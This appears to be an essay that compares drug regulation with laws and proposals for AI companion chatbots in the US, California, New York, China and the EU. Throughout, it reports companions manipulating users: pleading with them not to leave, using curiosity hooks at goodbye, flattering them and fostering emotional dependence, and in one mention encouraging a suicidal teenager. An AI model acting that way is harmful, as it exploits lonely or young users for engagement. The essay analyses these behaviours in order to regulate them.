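In most places, a chatbot company doesn't have to find out whether its users are better off after a month. It can release a new companion as soon as the software works. In the United States, the maker of an antidepressant must test the drug on animals and then on people, and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective, before selling it. This takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary by the law professor Gaia Bernstein.

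Bernstein thinks companions should face similar scrutiny because they can also harm people's health. But drug regulation combines several safeguards, and a companion could have some of them without the others:

| Safeguard | For an antidepressant | Closest equivalent for a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before sale | The maker compares the drug with a placebo, usually for some weeks. | The company compares users with people who do something else, for long enough to see dependence. |
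| Stated purpose | The label names the conditions the drug treats. | The company says what the companion is for and shows that it works. |
| Dose | Trials establish a safe range, and the doctor chooses within it. | A limit on time, or on how strongly the chatbot invites a bond. |
| Prescriber | A doctor judges whether the drug suits the patient. | Nobody, or a parent if the user is a child. |
| Warnings | The leaflet lists side effects, with the gravest in a box. | A notice that the chatbot is an AI, or that some users become dependent. |
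| Monitoring | The maker reports serious side effects after the drug goes on sale. | The company reports crises and signs of dependence. |
| Recall | The maker withdraws a harmful product, usually voluntarily. | An update removes a harmful feature, or the company withdraws the companion. |

Dose, prescriber and warnings are the parts of drug regulation with the most doubtful equivalents in emotional AI. Twenty milligrams of fluoxetine is the same amount for everyone, but one person may spend an hour with an AI companion on a crossword and another may spend it on a declaration of love. Kirk and colleagues found more signs of dependence with friendlier chatbots, even though sessions lasted only five to ten minutes. The dose that matters may therefore be the strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking, which a limit on hours would not reduce.

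Requiring a prescription for emotional AI would do most adults more harm than good. Before a doctor could prescribe an AI companion to Ruth, the retired bus driver, someone would have to decide that her loneliness was a medical condition, when her problem is that she lacks ways to meet people.

Warnings help when people learn something new from them. The boxed warning on antidepressants concerns suicidal thoughts in children and young adults, a risk few patients would expect from a drug meant to relieve depression. Ruth already knows that her companion is software, and knowing it probably doesn't protect her from flattery. If the company earns more when she stays longer, telling her so would be more useful.

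### Therapy chatbots and the FDA

Some chatbots already fall under the FDA's rules. Software counts as a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose or treat a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Therabot would therefore need the agency's permission if a company sold it as a treatment for depression. Replika, which is sold as a friend, doesn't need permission, even if a depressed user talks to it in the same way. The FDA also generally leaves alone low-risk products that claim only to promote wellness. In late 2025 it was collecting public comments on mental health devices that use generative AI.

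Many state laws also depend on what a product claims to be. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count at least eight states with separate laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or claim they can. Several companion chatbot laws also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

These rules protect people from fake therapists, but they also reward companies for promising less. The Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot in a randomised trial, but a company that wanted to sell it as treatment would still face years of scrutiny. A competitor that had tested nothing could avoid that scrutiny and offer much the same conversations if it marketed them as friendship.

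Drug law has a similar gap. American shops sell the herb St John's wort as a supplement that supports a positive mood. Sellers don't have to prove to the FDA that it works, provided they don't claim on the label that it treats depression. In this respect, the United States currently treats AI companions more like St John's wort than like Prozac.

### Approval and recall

*From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), proposes to close the gap by regulating companions for their impact on health, whatever their makers intend. Before launch, a company would have to show that its companion stays within guardrails meant to prevent the gravest failures, such as encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting a child, and that it doesn't foster excessive use or displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harms and changes in how people use the product,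 such as how many hours they spend on it. An agency could order a recall. Bernstein leaves open whether that agency should be the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

Recall is the most urgent part of the proposal, because many AI companions are already on the market. Bernstein points out that carmakers and drug companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, knowing that a regulator could force them to. Carmakers can now fix some faults with a remote software update, and a companion company could remove a harmful feature in the same way. A common standard would also help companies that want to behave better. At present, a company that stops its companion from pleading with users to stay may lose them to a rival that allows it.

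Bernstein also argues that the bills people call bans on AI companions for minors are really recalls, because a company could return to the market with a safer design. She compares this to drug approval, where more than a third of applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

This comparison is less convincing. A recall normally follows a defect found in a particular product. A ban on all companions for under-18s would include untested ones, and even Flourish, in which De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells. Some of the bills prohibit simulated companionship itself, so a chatbot that complied would no longer be a companion. These bills resemble a minimum age for buying alcohol. Such a limit may well be justified, but its supporters should defend it as a restriction rather than as a recall.

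The shift from intent to impact is a better idea, because it would stop companies from escaping scrutiny by changing their advertising. But many things affect health, including dating apps, novels and divorce, so a regulator would need to say how much impact is enough. The long-term surveys and Kirk and colleagues' trial don't support a claim as strong as Bernstein's, that companions "actively accelerate" the loneliness epidemic. Her case is much stronger for rare, grave failures, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager. Averages are of little use in judging such failures, and a regulator has good reason to act on a few well-documented cases.

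Her conditions for approval are also stricter than the FDA's in one respect, because they cover only harms, while the FDA accepts drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. An AI companion that greatly relieved the loneliness of housebound people, but led a few of them to phone their friends less, would fail Bernstein's test even though it might pass the FDA's. In her brief, she sets aside therapy and elderly care, where the benefits are most likely to outweigh such harms.

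### What approval did not change about drug companies

Antidepressants went through all these trials, and their makers still had a financial interest in more people considering themselves ill. The bioethicist Carl Elliott described this incentive in *Happiness and Sadness* (2002), a session of the President's Council on Bioethics. American patients need a prescription for antidepressants, and doctors prescribe for recognised disorders, so drug makers gain customers when the definition of a disorder is broadened.

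By 2002 the FDA had approved SSRIs for depression, social phobia, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and severe premenstrual symptoms. Elliott accepted that the drugs helped people with these conditions, and he didn't accuse the companies of inventing diseases. But the boundary between shyness and social phobia is vague, so a company can broaden what counts as social phobia. GlaxoSmithKline spent more than $91 million in 2000 on advertising Paxil to the public, which Elliott said was more than Nike spent on its top shoes.

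He was most critical of psychiatrists, who were supposed to guard the boundary. Some ran trials for the drug companies, owned shares in them or signed articles the companies had ghostwritten. The *New England Journal of Medicine* once published an article on antidepressants whose authors had so many ties to industry that the journal could only list them all on its website.

A simplified comparison shows where the sellers' interests differ:

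drug revenue = patients × doses per patient × price per dose

advertising revenue = users × minutes per user × revenue per minute

The label and the doctor largely determine how many doses a patient takes, so a drug company grows mainly by finding more patients. It can't adjust fluoxetine to make people want more of it, and has to pursue sales through advertisements, diagnoses and doctors. A company that makes an AI companion can adjust the companion to make people want more of it, and nothing fixes the number of minutes each person spends with it. Bernstein says that these companies increasingly rely on advertising, as social media companies do. Subscriptions weaken the link between minutes and revenue, but the company still needs people to renew.

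Elliott's warning suggests two dangers in a system of approval. If companies could sell AI companions only as a treatment, they would have a reason to promote loneliness as a disorder, and diagnostic bracket creep would begin again. If outside experts had to certify companions as safe, companies would have a reason to try to win those experts' favor.

### What the laws demand

No government yet requires its approval before a company can sell an ordinary AI companion. The rules that exist borrow other safeguards, and several take effect only in 2027:

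| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Everyone |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties for known minors |
| China's rules on emotional AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users |
| New York's S9051B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Minors |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | All users, with extra duties for minors |
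| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Minors |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Minors |

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), relies mainly on warnings. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they won't have to report signs of dependence.

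Washington's HB 2225 also forbids companies to use manipulative techniques that foster emotional dependence in minors, such as mimicking a romantic partnership or simulating distress, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). A chatbot that tells a minor "Please don't leave, I need you!" would presumably be simulating distress. SB 243 has no comparable ban (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

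New York goes further. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" and defines companions broadly enough to include general chatbots. When talking with a minor, a chatbot may not flatter, suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship, present anything as its personal opinion or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. Some of the listed features, such as encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret, are harmful in almost any form. But the ban on questions would also stop a chatbot from asking a shy teenager how she felt after a party, which might help her understand her feelings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum complained that several categories were broad or undefined, according to Marc Levy's Associated Press report, *New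 York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

Adam's Law comes closest to drug regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 as part of a package described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company that lets children use its AI companion must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. By default, a child can use the companion for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support.

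But the company assesses its own product, and no official has to agree before it goes on sale. Independent auditors will start checking compliance by 2029. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules address the crudest conflicts of interest that Elliott described, but an auditor who hopes for another contract in two years still has a reason to be lenient. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, and these probably include many that make only AI companions.

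The law also deletes SB 243's extra duties towards users known to be minors, and its text doesn't delay the deletion until the new duties start in July 2027. For the first half of that year, California's children may have neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits.

China's rules protect adults as well. According to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), a provider must remind anyone who has used a companion for more than two hours without a break, and show an alert to users with signs of excessive dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once, and the provider may not prolong the conversation. This exit rule directly addresses the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how much companionship is too much. The dependence alert is weaker, because it only states that the content comes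 from an AI.

In the EU, the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness might count as a social situation, but the requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the Act to emotional AI. A curiosity hook that delays someone by 80 seconds surely doesn't cause significant harm, though a year of such hooks might.

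The proposed KIDS Act would fill part of this gap for minors. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small firms, monitor them afterwards.

New York, California and the EU proposal all restrict a chatbot's memory, because a companion that remembers past conversations feels more like a friend. Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday evening, a chatbot that has forgotten them by Tuesday may not understand what a new remark means. The KIDS Act and Adam's Law make exceptions for safety. The text of New York's law has no such exception, and it bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about his mental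 health more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The state's attorney general can issue further rules and should first address the case of minors who have mentioned suicidal thoughts.

### Conversation as speech

Unlike Prozac, an AI companion talks to its users, so a regulator would have to judge its conversations before approving it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power over speech. That protection matters to users as well as companies, because adults are normally free to hear flattery, bad advice and declarations of love.

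Bernstein replies that her proposal targets a product's function, not what it expresses. She cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through defective design, and she notes that courts have so far declined to treat companions' output as protected speech. The main ruling on companions is weak support for a whole system of regulation, because it came early in a lawsuit against Character.AI and the judge said only that she wasn't prepared to call the output speech at that stage.

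Her distinction works well for rules about how a product operates, such as a limit on push notifications, a duty to end the conversation when asked, or a ban on training a model to maximise the time people stay after saying goodbye. A rule against flattery would regulate content, because whether a reply flatters depends on what it says. New York's ban on personal opinions is even more clearly about content. Courts may accept such rules for children, but a similar law for adults would be much harder to defend, and rightly so, because Ruth should be able to ask for a companion that compliments her garden.

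### Models that change after approval

A company could change its AI companion the day after an agency approved it. Bernstein sees this as a reason to monitor a companion for as long as it is in use, especially since the company's motives in designing it may also change, for example when it starts selling advertising.

Adam's Law deals with the problem by requiring a new risk assessment whenever an update "materially changes" how a companion functions or performs. This requirement could miss the changes that matter most for emotion. Most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer still did well on standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests could honestly conclude that nothing material had changed.

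A better approach is to keep the tests fixed and let the model change. A company could, for example, run De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit automatically on every update. The FDA already does something similar for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a plan that sets out which changes the maker will make and how it will test them, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each change.

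Feeds are even less suited to one-time approval, because their content changes with every post. Regular risk assessments, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms, fit them better.

### Measuring dependence before release

A farewell test takes minutes, but dependence develops over weeks or months. Roeingh describes a companion that tells a child it missed her, promises always to be there and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, so a company would need a trial to find the problem because checking replies one at a time would miss it.

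The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two risks, p₁ and p₂, at the usual standard of significance, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a difference like the one in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the risks were about 25% and 21%, a company would need to follow about 1,730 people in each group for at least a month. A start-up with a few thousand users could not afford such a trial, though OpenAI easily could, so requiring one might leave the market to the largest companies.

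Drug trials have the same weakness. The FDA required the boxed warning about suicidal thoughts in children in 2004, more than sixteen years after it approved Prozac. It had pooled 24 trials with over 4,400 young patients, in which about 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on placebo had such thoughts or behaviour. By the formula above, a single trial would have needed about 1,140 patients in each group to detect this difference reliably. Regulators approve drugs despite such gaps because they expect to learn more once the drugs are on sale.

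Dependence is hard to predict, which is therefore a reason to monitor for it rather than a reason to reject regulation. AI companies can in some ways monitor more easily than drug makers, since they have records of how long each person talks and at what hour. Bernstein notes that they already collect such data for their own purposes. These records don't show whether Ruth has stopped answering her friend's calls, so a company would also have to ask a sample of users about their lives outside the app.

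### What lonely people could lose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for effective rules, but opposes bans for all minors, age checks for all users, time limits and warning labels. She argues that these rules cut children off from useful tools, or inconvenience adults, without addressing the documented harms. She also warns against an "addiction" narrative and against scapegoating sycophancy. She prefers a device setting that parents switch on once to mark the user as a child, better parental controls, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and more research.

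Some of this fits the evidence. Notices that a chatbot is an AI probably do little, and people in one trial gave up Replika more readily than word games, which is hard to reconcile with claims that it is addictive. But sycophancy deserves some of the blame it gets, because it affected people's satisfaction with their real social interactions in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment. Parental controls also work only if parents use them. California's compromise seems sensible because its time limits apply unless a parent decides otherwise.

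ITIF's proposals are about children, but the risk of depriving people is greater for lonely adults, because no parent can exempt them from a rule. The Chinese report describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who asks an AI assistant about her diabetes and her houseplants, and likes that it never grows impatient when she repeats herself. If AI companions had to wait nine years for approval, people like her would lose a real benefit, even if it is mostly comfort for an evening.

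Rules can also lead companies to withdraw products that aren't forbidden. According to the same report, three of China's largest AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, suspended their customised characters, including virtual partners and recreations of dead relatives, around the time the new rules arrived. Some users may be better off without these characters, but for others the suspension may have been like losing Replika or GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have planned for that.

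### Which safeguards to borrow

For adults, the most useful parts of drug regulation to borrow are testing, honest claims, monitoring and recall. A company should test each version for known faults, such as manipulative farewells and dangerous replies to suicidal users, and publish the results. If it advertises relief from loneliness, it should support the claim with a trial that has a fair comparison group. It should report serious harm to a regulator that can order it to fix the product. These measures don't require a doctor, a diagnosis or a nine-year wait.

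Full approval before sale makes sense for a chatbot that claims to treat an illness, as the FDA's rules already provide. It may also make sense for companions aimed at children, who are less able to judge what they are using and have more to lose if they don't learn to get on with other people. For other emotional AI, the evidence of harm is too weak and the products too varied to justify keeping them all off the market until approved.

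The owner of a recalled car loses the use of it for a day or two, but people grieve for companions, so a recall should repair a companion where possible instead of withdrawing it. Bernstein uses the same distress to argue for acting quickly, before more people become attached. If a regulator found that Ruth's companion pleaded with her whenever she said goodbye, it could order the company to remove the plea within days and leave the rest of the companion unchanged. If the whole product had to be withdrawn, she should have some weeks' notice, unless the danger was too great to wait.
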